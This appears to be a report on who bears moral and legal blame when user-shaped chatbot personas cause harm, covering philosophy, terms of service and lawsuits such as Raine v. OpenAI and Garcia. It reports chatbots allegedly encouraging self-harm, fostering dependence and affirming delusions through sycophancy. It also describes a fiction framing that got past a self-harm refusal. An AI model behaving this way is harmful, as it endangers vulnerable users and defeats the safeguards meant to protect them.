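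Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users who mention self-harm or are in crisis. Its minimum age in the United States had been 13, and in late October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from the platform. Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged behavior, which is mildly encouraging, but the test used a later version of the product, without the original characters and conversations. Character.AI's changes make it difficult to argue that nothing more could have been done, but they don't prove that the earlier design was at fault, since a careful company would improve its safeguards anyway.

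Google's role is also disputed. Character.AI's two founders worked at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024. Google denies that it helped develop the product. If that is right, Character.AI alone made the choices about filters, age limits and crisis tools.

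## What a user can fairly be blamed for

When a persona gives a harmful reply that the company should have blocked, the company and the user who asked for the persona may share the blame. Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed only if they had control over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing. On control, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently.

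Knowledge is the harder condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem to be to blame. But he might be if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers call an earlier failure like this a "benighting act" because it leaves the person ignorant later.

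They disagree about how specific John's foresight must be. Some think he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Only the looser standard works for chatbots, because nobody can predict a model's exact words, and the stricter standard would therefore excuse both companies and users.

### Chatbots as fiction

Voinea and colleagues apply both conditions to chatbot companies. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe with props. When children play doctor, a cup can be a prop for a stethoscope. A novel is also a prop. Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* makes it true in the story that Myshkin has epilepsy, and no reader can change that. Readers can be moved by the story without believing it.

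In a conversation with a chatbot, the prop is the text. Ayrin fits this account well, since she said she didn't believe Leo was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". But the text also responds to the user. Ayrin set up the fiction through her instructions and then went along with what the model added, so Voinea and colleagues regard users like her as co-creators. They compare these conversations with novels and video games on four dimensions.

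| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Total before publication, very little afterward | Sets the rules and can patch them later | Sets the initial personality and limits, and can change both later |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each exchange |
| What the audience does | Reads and interprets | Plays within the rules | Helps to write the story |
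| Stopping points | Chapters and an ending | Often levels or missions, though some online worlds never stop | None built in |

Voinea and colleagues argue that anyone who makes something has a duty to take reasonable steps against harm that a prudent person could foresee. They don't think a chatbot company is less responsible than a novelist merely because its users control more of the content. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but he could not watch people read the book or change the copies they owned. A chatbot company can notice a recurring failure, such as encouraging self-harm, and correct it for everyone. It can therefore foresee general kinds of harm and take reasonable steps against them.

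A chatbot may tell a user that it missed her yesterday and recall what she said last month, in a window that looks like any messaging app. Voinea and colleagues call this fiction "leaky" because the design weakens the boundary between the story and real life. They argue that a company that has made the boundary harder to see cannot fairly put all the blame on a user who loses sight of it. They also think the responsible choice may be to withdraw the product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

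The theory of make-believe doesn't fit every user. Someone who sincerely believes he has discovered a conscious AI is not pretending. But the duty of care doesn't depend on that theory, so the conclusion about companies can hold without it.

### Testing the argument

The premise about monitoring is the weakest. A phone company could listen to its customers' calls, but few people would hold it responsible for threats made on those calls. And if being able to read chats made a company responsible, it could escape responsibility by encrypting them. Monitoring also works badly in the cases that matter most here. Voinea and colleagues concede that the tools struggle with sarcasm and context, and a threat in a mafia romance may just be part of the plot.

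The argument doesn't need most of this premise. Unlike a phone company, a chatbot company supplies half of the conversation. It can also foresee much without reading anyone's chats, and Voinea and colleagues accept that companies can anticipate some risks. OpenAI could have found the sycophancy in its April 2025 update by testing the model on invented conversations. A company that reads no chats is therefore still to blame if it fails to test its model or add reasonable safeguards. It is much less clearly to blame for missing one person's crisis in a chat that it had good reason to keep private. When a user downloads a model and runs it at home, the developer can neither monitor nor update it, so the argument covers only the decision to release it.

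The duty of care that Voinea and colleagues describe isn't limited to companies, so it also applies to an adult user who deliberately builds a persona. He knows what he asked for, why, and what else is happening in his life, and he can rewrite the instructions or stop. But he doesn't know how often the model fails, and he can't retrain it. It seems fair to blame him for what he asked for and its obvious consequences, and to blame the company for what such requests predictably lead to across many users.

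The user's and the company's shares of moral blame need not add up to 100%, as they must when a court divides damages. If each could easily have prevented a harm, both may be fully to blame, so evidence against the company doesn't automatically reduce the user's blame.

"Blame" is an awkward word when the user is the only person harmed. Ayrin may have been unwise to spend so much on Leo, and her husband could reasonably object to the secrecy, but she didn't wrong OpenAI by paying it. The practical question is whether her choice reduces the company's blame, and companies have an obvious interest in the answer. In the interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of companion apps said they had reported harmful experiences and got deflection, blame or silence in return.

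### Too many people to blame, or nobody

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to people, still leaves open whether users who adjusted a robot's behavior share responsibility for harm. Two older ideas help explain why the question is hard.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the group as a whole. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they had an excuse.

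Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives two pieces of advice for doing this. The first is to describe the outcome narrowly. We may be unable to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but able to say who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, it is easier to say who is to blame for Leo's remark about the $200 plan than for Leo as a whole. The second is to reject ignorance as an excuse when the fault is common and any competent person would expect it.

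Even then, the harm can be greater than the sum of everyone's individual faults. Thompson therefore recommends naming particular people to oversee an organization's design, so that it is clear whom to blame if the failure happens again. A government can appoint such a person. A developer, a deployer and a user don't share an organization, but the deployer is the natural choice because it usually sees the most. A person who runs his own agent, as MJ Rathbun's user did, has that job himself.

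Many hands is also one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit for machine learning. The others are excusing software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Blaming the computer is especially tempting when it has a name and a personality. Even some people who build their own companions feel that the agent chose for itself. Kieserman and colleagues note that public discussion of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, sometimes shifted blame from the company to the bot or to hostile users. Replika users who had trouble in their relationships with the bot tended to blame the developers.

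The second idea is the responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias notes that if a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, people blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, they blame the manufacturer. A machine's operating manual transfers control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. Matthias argues that this transfer fails for machines that keep learning while in use. In one of his examples, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and then injures a child. The maker could not have predicted the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on, so it may be unjust to blame anyone.

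User-shaped personas fall into this gap less often than they might seem to. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge nobody can read directly, with older systems that store facts and rules as symbols people can inspect and correct. A persona combines the two, because its weights are unreadable but most of what it has picked up from one user is stored as text that someone can read and delete.

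He also sets aside whether a manufacturer might be to blame for selling an adaptive machine without properly advertising its dangers, though much of the argument about chatbots concerns that question. And he dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of elevators work well doesn't rule out an error by one of them. That standard seems too strict. A company that knows its model sometimes endorses delusions can foresee that there will be another victim, even though it cannot say who.

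There might be nobody to hold accountable if an agent earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept running after its owner died. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating such an agent like a ship, which a court can seize when its owner is out of reach. Few personas need this, because most have a living user and an identifiable company. In the MJ Rathbun case, someone is responsible, but nobody has publicly identified them.

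### What people say about credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use AI can earn less credit for good results and still be blamed for bad ones. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, and AI reduces the need for all three, but people can be blamed for carelessness alone, which is as easy with AI as without it.

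Personalization might change this, because a model based on a person's own work is partly the product of that person's effort. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested this idea on 1,802 people in four countries in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024). Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post using a standard language model, a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or no AI, then skims and publishes it. The post turns out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

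| Country | Participants | Change in credit, personalized vs. standard model | Change in blame, personalized vs. standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | +14.3 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| United States | 463 | +17.6 | −2.7 (not significant) |
| China | 603 | +5.1 (not significant) | +5.3 |
| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 | +3.7 (not significant) |

The three significant increases in credit are moderate, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They brought Robin's credit close to the level for writing without AI, at least in the United Kingdom and the United States. A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore. The increase in blame in China was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes toward it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model than for using none.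 *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar increase in credit, in two studies of 774 people in the UK, when an image generator was personalized to the artist.

Participants everywhere blamed Robin more for the bad post than they credited Robin for the good one, even when Robin used no AI. The researchers caution that credit and blame were measured on different scales. The clearer result is that using a standard model lowered credit by 12 to 25 points compared with using no AI, while blame stayed the same or rose.

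These results apply only loosely to personas. Robin's model was personalized by fine-tuning, not by memory or custom instructions, and nobody rated the company. Robin could also read the post before it hurt anyone. One participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." A user whose persona harms him in a private chat has no chance to review what it says before it reaches him.

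### Four users

Suppose a man writes a persona to mock his former partner and has it message her every night. He meets both conditions for blame, even if he didn't foresee any particular insult. Doubting that the model would comply wouldn't excuse him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. He had no good reason to believe it was arsenic, but he seems no less to blame for that.

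His best defense is that the model went much further than he asked, for example by urging her to kill herself. That defense has some force if he would have stopped that message. But he chose the victim and let the persona write to her unsupervised, so he accepted the risk of something worse. The company is also to blame for failing to block the message, but that doesn't excuse him. MJ Rathbun's user is a harder case because, by their own account, they didn't aim the agent at anyone. They were at least careless, because they told an opinionated agent to blog often and didn't check its posts. Once they knew about the attack, they could no longer plead ignorance, and they kept the agent running for six days.

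The second user starts by asking about physics. Over three months he comes to believe that he and the persona have made a great discovery and that his family wants to suppress it. Each message goes only slightly further than the last. By the end he doesn't understand what is happening, partly because the persona keeps agreeing with him. He is to blame only if there was an earlier point at which he should have stopped. Some philosophers would add that he must have realized at that point that continuing was wrong and would probably mislead him. There is seldom such a point when each step is small, so he is mostly not to blame for the persona or for what it did to him.

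Critics of this strict view object that it excuses far too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she did not think of the danger. Treating everyone with a delusion as incapable of moral judgment can also be condescending, since a person can be wrong about physics and still know that he must not threaten his sister. The objection succeeds for some harms to other people, depending on what the user still understood, but it is weaker for the harm he suffered himself. A warning he dismissed while he was well counts against him much more than one the persona talked him out of heeding.

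A child's blame also depends on moral competence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* treats separately from knowledge. Sewell Setzer was 14. Even if he rewrote some replies to make them explicit, as Character.AI says, nobody could expect him to foresee what months of attachment to a chatbot might do to him. A child like him bears almost no blame for harm to himself. Even if he lies about his age, the company knows that some of its users are underage and can expect some of them to be vulnerable.

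How much blame a child deserves should depend on the kind of harm as well as the child's age, because teenagers can understand cruelty well before they understand emotional dependence. A 15-year-old who builds a persona to humiliate a classmate knows that humiliation hurts, so they seem to deserve some blame, though less than an adult would.

The fourth user spends an angry evening complaining about his sister. The product infers that he wants to cut ties with her and saves this as a memory. Weeks later, the persona encourages him to stop speaking to her. He neither wrote the memory nor knew about it, so he isn't to blame for its effect on the advice.

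ChatGPT lets users view their saved memories or a summary of them, so one could object that he could have looked. John gets little sympathy if he ignored the sign above the button, but that sign explained what the button did. A memory page shows a note without showing how it will change later advice, which even researchers need many runs to measure. An ordinary user has no general duty to keep checking it. He does have a reason to check once the persona has brought up the supposed rift several times, and someone whose agent can email other people should check from the start. He also remains responsible for what he does with the advice. If he sends his sister a cruel letter that the persona drafted, the hidden memory helps explain the draft, but he, like Robin, could have read it properly before sending it.

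## What platform rules and terms of service assign to users

Chatbot users accept a contract that makes them responsible for much more than they could fairly be blamed for. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, users own the model's replies and are responsible for them, as well as for what they type. If Ayrin opened her account today, she would own and be responsible for Leo's remark that the $200 plan was worth the cost, although OpenAI's model wrote it about OpenAI's own product.

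Ownership mainly settles who may copy or sell the text, so it is poor evidence of who wrote it. The definitions also fit memory badly, because they cover what a user provides and receives but not a note that the product inferred and never showed him. Users must also evaluate replies before using or sharing them. That is reasonable for a business letter, but a companion's reply can do harm as soon as the user reads it.

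### How the contracts compare

Anthropic and Character.AI divide responsibility between themselves and users in much the same way. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) quotes Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025. The details for Character.AI come from two contract-analysis sites, Terms.Law and ConductAtlas (*Perpetual Irrevocable Content License*).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
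|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The user owns the output | The user gets any rights Anthropic has in the output | The user keeps title to a character, but the company may use it "for any purpose" |
| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater | $100 or the amount paid |
| Minors | 13 and over, with a parent's permission under 18 | Adults only | Announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025 |

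OpenAI and Anthropic both add that people use the service at their own risk. The caps on damages are tiny compared with the harms in this report. A year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan would raise OpenAI's cap to $240. Ayrin paid for the $200 plan at least twice, so the cap for her would be at least $400.

OpenAI and Character.AI also send most disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, and they rule out class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of accepting either company's terms. But a harmful persona may take months to develop, so the deadline may pass long before a user has any reason to opt out.

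The companies seem to differ most on indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI requires it only from businesses and organizations. ConductAtlas reports that Character.AI requires it from ordinary users, even for claims over a death. If so, someone who wrote a character for fun could in theory owe the company money after a stranger was harmed. The report about Character.AI needs checking against the company's contract, since ConductAtlas's summaries of OpenAI's terms don't match OpenAI's own page.

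OpenAI has separate rules for people who build custom versions of ChatGPT for others. Its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make these builders "solely responsible" for their instructions and for any output based on them. The clause begins "As between you and OpenAI", so it only divides responsibility between those two parties and doesn't determine what either owes a person the chatbot harms. "Solely" is hard to defend as a description of what caused the output, because the same instructions can produce very different replies from different models.

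The same document makes users of "dots", OpenAI's agents, responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. Users must supervise them more closely when the possible consequences are more serious. This rule is fairer because users decide what access to give an agent and can review what it sends. It would have fit the case of MJ Rathbun, an agent whose user didn't check its posts.

Terms for AI coding tools follow the same pattern as those for companion apps. Treude compared 14 policy documents covering nine tools and found that providers consistently gave users both rights in the output and responsibility for it. GitHub, for example, makes users fully responsible for suggestions from its Copilot assistant, and Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them. Treude argues that these contracts treat an agent's behavior as an extension of the user's intent, however much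 the agent did unsupervised. He considers this coherent when a programmer closely supervises the tool, but less so as agents do more on their own.

OpenAI also forbids harmful or abusive activity and attempts to bypass its safety measures. Ayrin's explicit chats would probably have broken a rule like that, but Hill mentions warnings and no suspension. Another clause lets OpenAI overlook a breach and still enforce the rule later. A company can therefore charge a subscriber for months while she breaks a rule, then cite the rule when something goes wrong.

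### What users may change

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution give users much less power over a persona than the contracts imply.

Users rank low in the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec. They can change the model's tone or ask it to play a character, but neither users nor deployers can override the root rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. Disguising forbidden material doesn't make it acceptable. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the model should not engage in romantic role play with teenagers, even if they present it as fiction.

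Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, generally gives Anthropic the most trust, then deployers, then users. The order isn't strict, because users have some protections that deployers can't remove. A deployer can give Claude a different name and personality, but can't make it abandon its principles or tell someone who sincerely asks that it is human. A deployer also can't stop Claude from directing a user to emergency services when a life is at risk. Users can ask for harsh feedback or crude language. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk.

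The constitution compares Claude to an actor, who can play many parts while keeping the same values. It has only a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with weapons capable of mass casualties. Encouraging self-harm isn't on that list, so Anthropic relies on the model's judgment in those cases. This allows for serious fiction about suicide but makes it harder to predict where a persona should stop.

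These documents weaken the argument that a user alone made a harmful persona. The company chose to allow any persona that stayed within its published limits, and if a persona crossed a limit that users supposedly can't lift, the company's training or safeguards also failed. OpenAI warned in its February 2025 Model Spec that the assistant might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions", a passage that the lawyers in *Raine v. OpenAI* later quoted.

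The companies reasonably reply that these documents describe goals. If courts treated every lapse as a broken promise, companies would publish less. This seems right, since a lapse doesn't prove carelessness, but a lapse still counts against the claim that the user alone was responsible.

Public claims about safety can also create legal trouble. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

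### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case testing terms of service as a defense concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their fullest statement of the case is the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year. The following is the parents' account, and no court has ruled on it.

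Unlike Ayrin, Adam did not design a persona. The complaint mentions no custom instructions, and the memory feature was on by default. Adam came to confide in the chatbot over months of conversation, while its memory recorded that he was 16 and had called it his "primary lifeline". The chatbot allegedly advised him against opening up to his mother, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a note. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

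The family brings seven claims. Two are for defective design and failure to warn under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Two more are for negligence on the same grounds. The other three are an unfair business practices claim, a wrongful death claim, and a "survival" claim for what Adam himself suffered.

The complaint also addresses a possible misuse defense, in which OpenAI would argue that the harm came from a use it forbade or could not foresee. The complaint states that Adam used the product in a "reasonably foreseeable manner" and that it reached him unchanged. The second point is more complicated for a chatbot than for a ladder, because Adam's messages changed the model's input, though not its weights. OpenAI could therefore argue that he helped turn the product into something else. The family's best answer is that the memory feature is designed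 to adapt the product to its user.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024 the company instructed it instead to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care. The family says these changes put engagement ahead of safety.

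The complaint overstates this somewhat. It describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text it quotes is narrower, and the 2025 edition still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the replies were as alleged, they broke OpenAI's newer rules too. That would help OpenAI rebut the charge that it designed the model to behave this way, but it would weaken any claim that Adam was responsible for the behavior.

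OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to PC Gamer, the company argued that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI cited its ban on using the product for suicide or self-harm. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, reports that the company also relied on limited liability.

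OpenAI also disputed the cause of death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its position that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

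The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). He also pointed to the two changes to the Model Spec.

The best evidence of misuse is an exchange from March 2025. Adam asked about a method, and ChatGPT responded with crisis resources. When he then said he was "building a character", it answered him. This looks like a user getting around a safeguard, but he may have learned how from ChatGPT, which had shortly before offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". By the family's account, he also spoke openly about his intentions at other times, including in the final conversation, and ChatGPT kept engaging.

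OpenAI's defense is weakest where it calls the use "unforeseeable." OpenAI had already thought of this use, because it had forbidden it, and its Model Spec included instructions for responding to suicidal users. It is also strange for OpenAI to treat a person in crisis as a rule-breaker in its contract and as someone to support in its Model Spec. The failure would not have been hard to test for, either. The complaint cites OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI published the lower figure after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what the company knew earlier, but it does show that a more realistic test could have revealed the problem.

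The argument about causation is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the terms. The complaint itself quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The 100 referrals also matter, though less if the same chatbot was discouraging him from talking to his mother. But a product can make an existing danger worse, so his earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question of causation either.

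The law firm Tyson & Mendes had expected OpenAI to argue that it only provided a tool under its terms and never acted as a caregiver. The counterargument is that a company whose product creates a danger must act reasonably even if it has no such role. No reported ruling has yet decided whether the misuse defense works. The case is now coordinated with others in San Francisco, where the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

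### When the clauses fail

A company can enforce its terms as a contract, for example by capping damages at $100. It can also cite them as evidence that the user did something he knew was forbidden, even if they turn out to be unenforceable as a contract.

Minors are the clearest case. California's Family Code lets people cancel most contracts they made as minors, either before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or personal representative can cancel instead. Adam's parents could therefore try to remove any liability cap or arbitration clause that applied to his account. OpenAI could still argue that he had misused the product, but a rule buried in a contract is weak evidence of what a 16-year-old understood. The relevant terms are those in force while he was using ChatGPT, since the current ones took effect more than eight months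 after he died.

The parents' wrongful death claim is for their own losses, so their son Adam's agreement with OpenAI would not ordinarily limit what they can recover. The terms are more likely to limit the survival claim, because it is essentially the lawsuit Adam could have brought if he had lived.

Caps are also weak against claims for serious injury. California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court applied this to caps on damages for willful injury. California courts don't let manufacturers disclaim strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer. That rule would help the Raines only if ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI's terms apply the cap only as far as the law permits.

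Consumer law can override some terms of service. In Britain, a business cannot use its terms to exclude or limit liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and EU law bars businesses from contracting out of product liability. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Europe. American courts can refuse to enforce terms that are grossly one-sided and that the customer had no real chance to negotiate. Arbitration clauses are harder to defeat because federal law favors them, but they don't always protect other companies. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California would not let Microsoft force the users' claims into arbitration.

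The clauses are weakest against people who never agreed to them. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. It has also raised a free-speech defense. None of these arguments depends on the terms the gunman accepted when he opened his account. Scott Shambaugh likewise never agreed to any terms that MJ Rathbun's user accepted from a model provider.

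The terms can still determine who finally pays. If a business builds a persona on ChatGPT and the persona injures an outsider, the outsider can sue OpenAI, and OpenAI can then ask the business to reimburse it under the indemnity clause. The clause is worth little to OpenAI if the business is one person running a small companion site.

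## How courts divide liability

When no contract settles who pays for an injury, courts apply tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs that cause harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have applied it to chatbot personas only in early rulings. The fullest is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google.

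The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The May 2025 ruling therefore made no finding about why Setzer died or who was at fault.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only if a product caused the injury, and Character.AI argued that it provided a service. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, and Conway cited failed lawsuits that blamed violence on video games. But a Florida court held in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

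Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia also complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. That complaint is closer to one about ideas, but Conway reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

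This approach helps people who wrote part of their own persona. Ayrin wrote Leo's 26 words of instructions, but she didn't design ChatGPT's memory or train the model to be agreeable. Design is hard to separate from content in a chatbot, though, because a design problem such as sycophancy shows up only as words. Looking across many users may help. A tendency that appears in thousands of unrelated conversations looks like a feature of the product, while one cruel remark in one role play is easier to treat as content.

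The ruling also matters to developers that supply a model for another company's app. Conway said that Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to Google's public technology. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and provided computing services tailored to Character.AI, so Conway let her sue Google as a component maker. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in integrating the component into a product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that rents the same model to every customer would have a better defense on the second ground than on the first.

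Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia had cited Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models.

### Defects and warnings

Many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are in California, where a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

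*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) discusses developers' argument that these tests are a poor fit for a model's output. The argument is reasonable when a design is judged by a single reply, since the same model can write a harmful reply once and a good one the next time. It is weaker when a design is judged by its failure rate, because Moore and colleagues found that some models failed far more often than others on the same conversations. A plaintiff could use such a gap as evidence that a safer design was feasible, provided both models were available at the time of the injury.

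Both tests assume that people use the product in a reasonably foreseeable way, which includes giving it foreseeable instructions. A company that sells a romantic companion app can expect some customers to ask for a jealous companion, so it has to make the app reasonably safe for them too.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. According to Conway's ruling, this claim fails in Florida if the plaintiff ignored existing warnings or already knew the risks, because a better warning would have changed nothing. A user who wrote a persona may not have known how the model would behave after three months. Ayrin's orange warnings were about explicit content, so the fact that she ignored them is weak evidence that she would have ignored a warning about dependence or overspending.

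Garcia's claim rests on her statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Character.AI's founders objected that she hadn't described any habit of reading warnings or restricting his use of technology, but Conway knew of no authority that required her to describe one.

### When the user performs the last act

Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken custody of that person. Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have physical custody of her son. Conway found a possible duty on a different ground, that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers and released the app anyway, which was enough for the claim to proceed.

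California may be harder for plaintiffs. Its courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant meant to cause serious distress or left the person unable to resist the impulse. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that a church's counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The families suing OpenAI can reply that they allege ChatGPT made things worse, not merely that it failed to help.

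The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the first eight coordinated cases also claim negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a law meant to protect people counts as carelessness. These claims cite California's ban on assisting suicide. It is unclear whether a statute written for people who knowingly help someone die applies to a company whose model produced the words.

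A user's own contribution to the harm doesn't defeat a claim. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and a harm can have several such causes. Replay tests could help civil plaintiffs because they usually only have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. In the earlier invented example of a man who had stopped taking his medicine, most of the harmful replies depended on the memory, and most also depended on his instructions. A court could therefore find that both the memory and the instructions caused the reply he received. He would still need other evidence that the reply led to his injury.

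### Misuse and alteration

A company can also argue that someone misused or modified its product. In California, this is a complete defense only if the misuse or modification was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Lesser misuse can still reduce the damages. In the Raine case, OpenAI's own rules make the complete defense hard to establish.

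Custom instructions hardly count as an unforeseeable alteration, because the company built the feature that accepts them. The same applies to the edits Setzer allegedly made to his chatbot's replies with Character.AI's own edit button. A jailbreak is easier to call unforeseeable, although companies test for jailbreaks because they expect them. The alteration defense is probably strongest for a developer whose model somebody downloaded and retrained to remove its refusals, because the model that caused the harm then has different weights from the one the developer released.

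In *Garcia*, the court cited allegations that custom characters rely mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. But it described the user's degree of influence as uncertain, both for these characters and for the "personas" that users write to represent themselves. If the case had gone to trial, a replay test with and without the user-written text could have reduced this uncertainty.

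### Free speech

Character.AI's main defense was the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the characters' speech.

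Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller who had been allowed to challenge a law against selling to young men. But at that stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's choice of message from an AI tool that makes the choice itself.

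AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling a mistake, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the free-speech group FIRE, described its First Amendment analysis as cursory. The critics seem right that it would be odd to give a printed story full protection and an interactive one none. But even if a chatbot's replies are speech, a court could still hold a company liable for failing to check users' ages.

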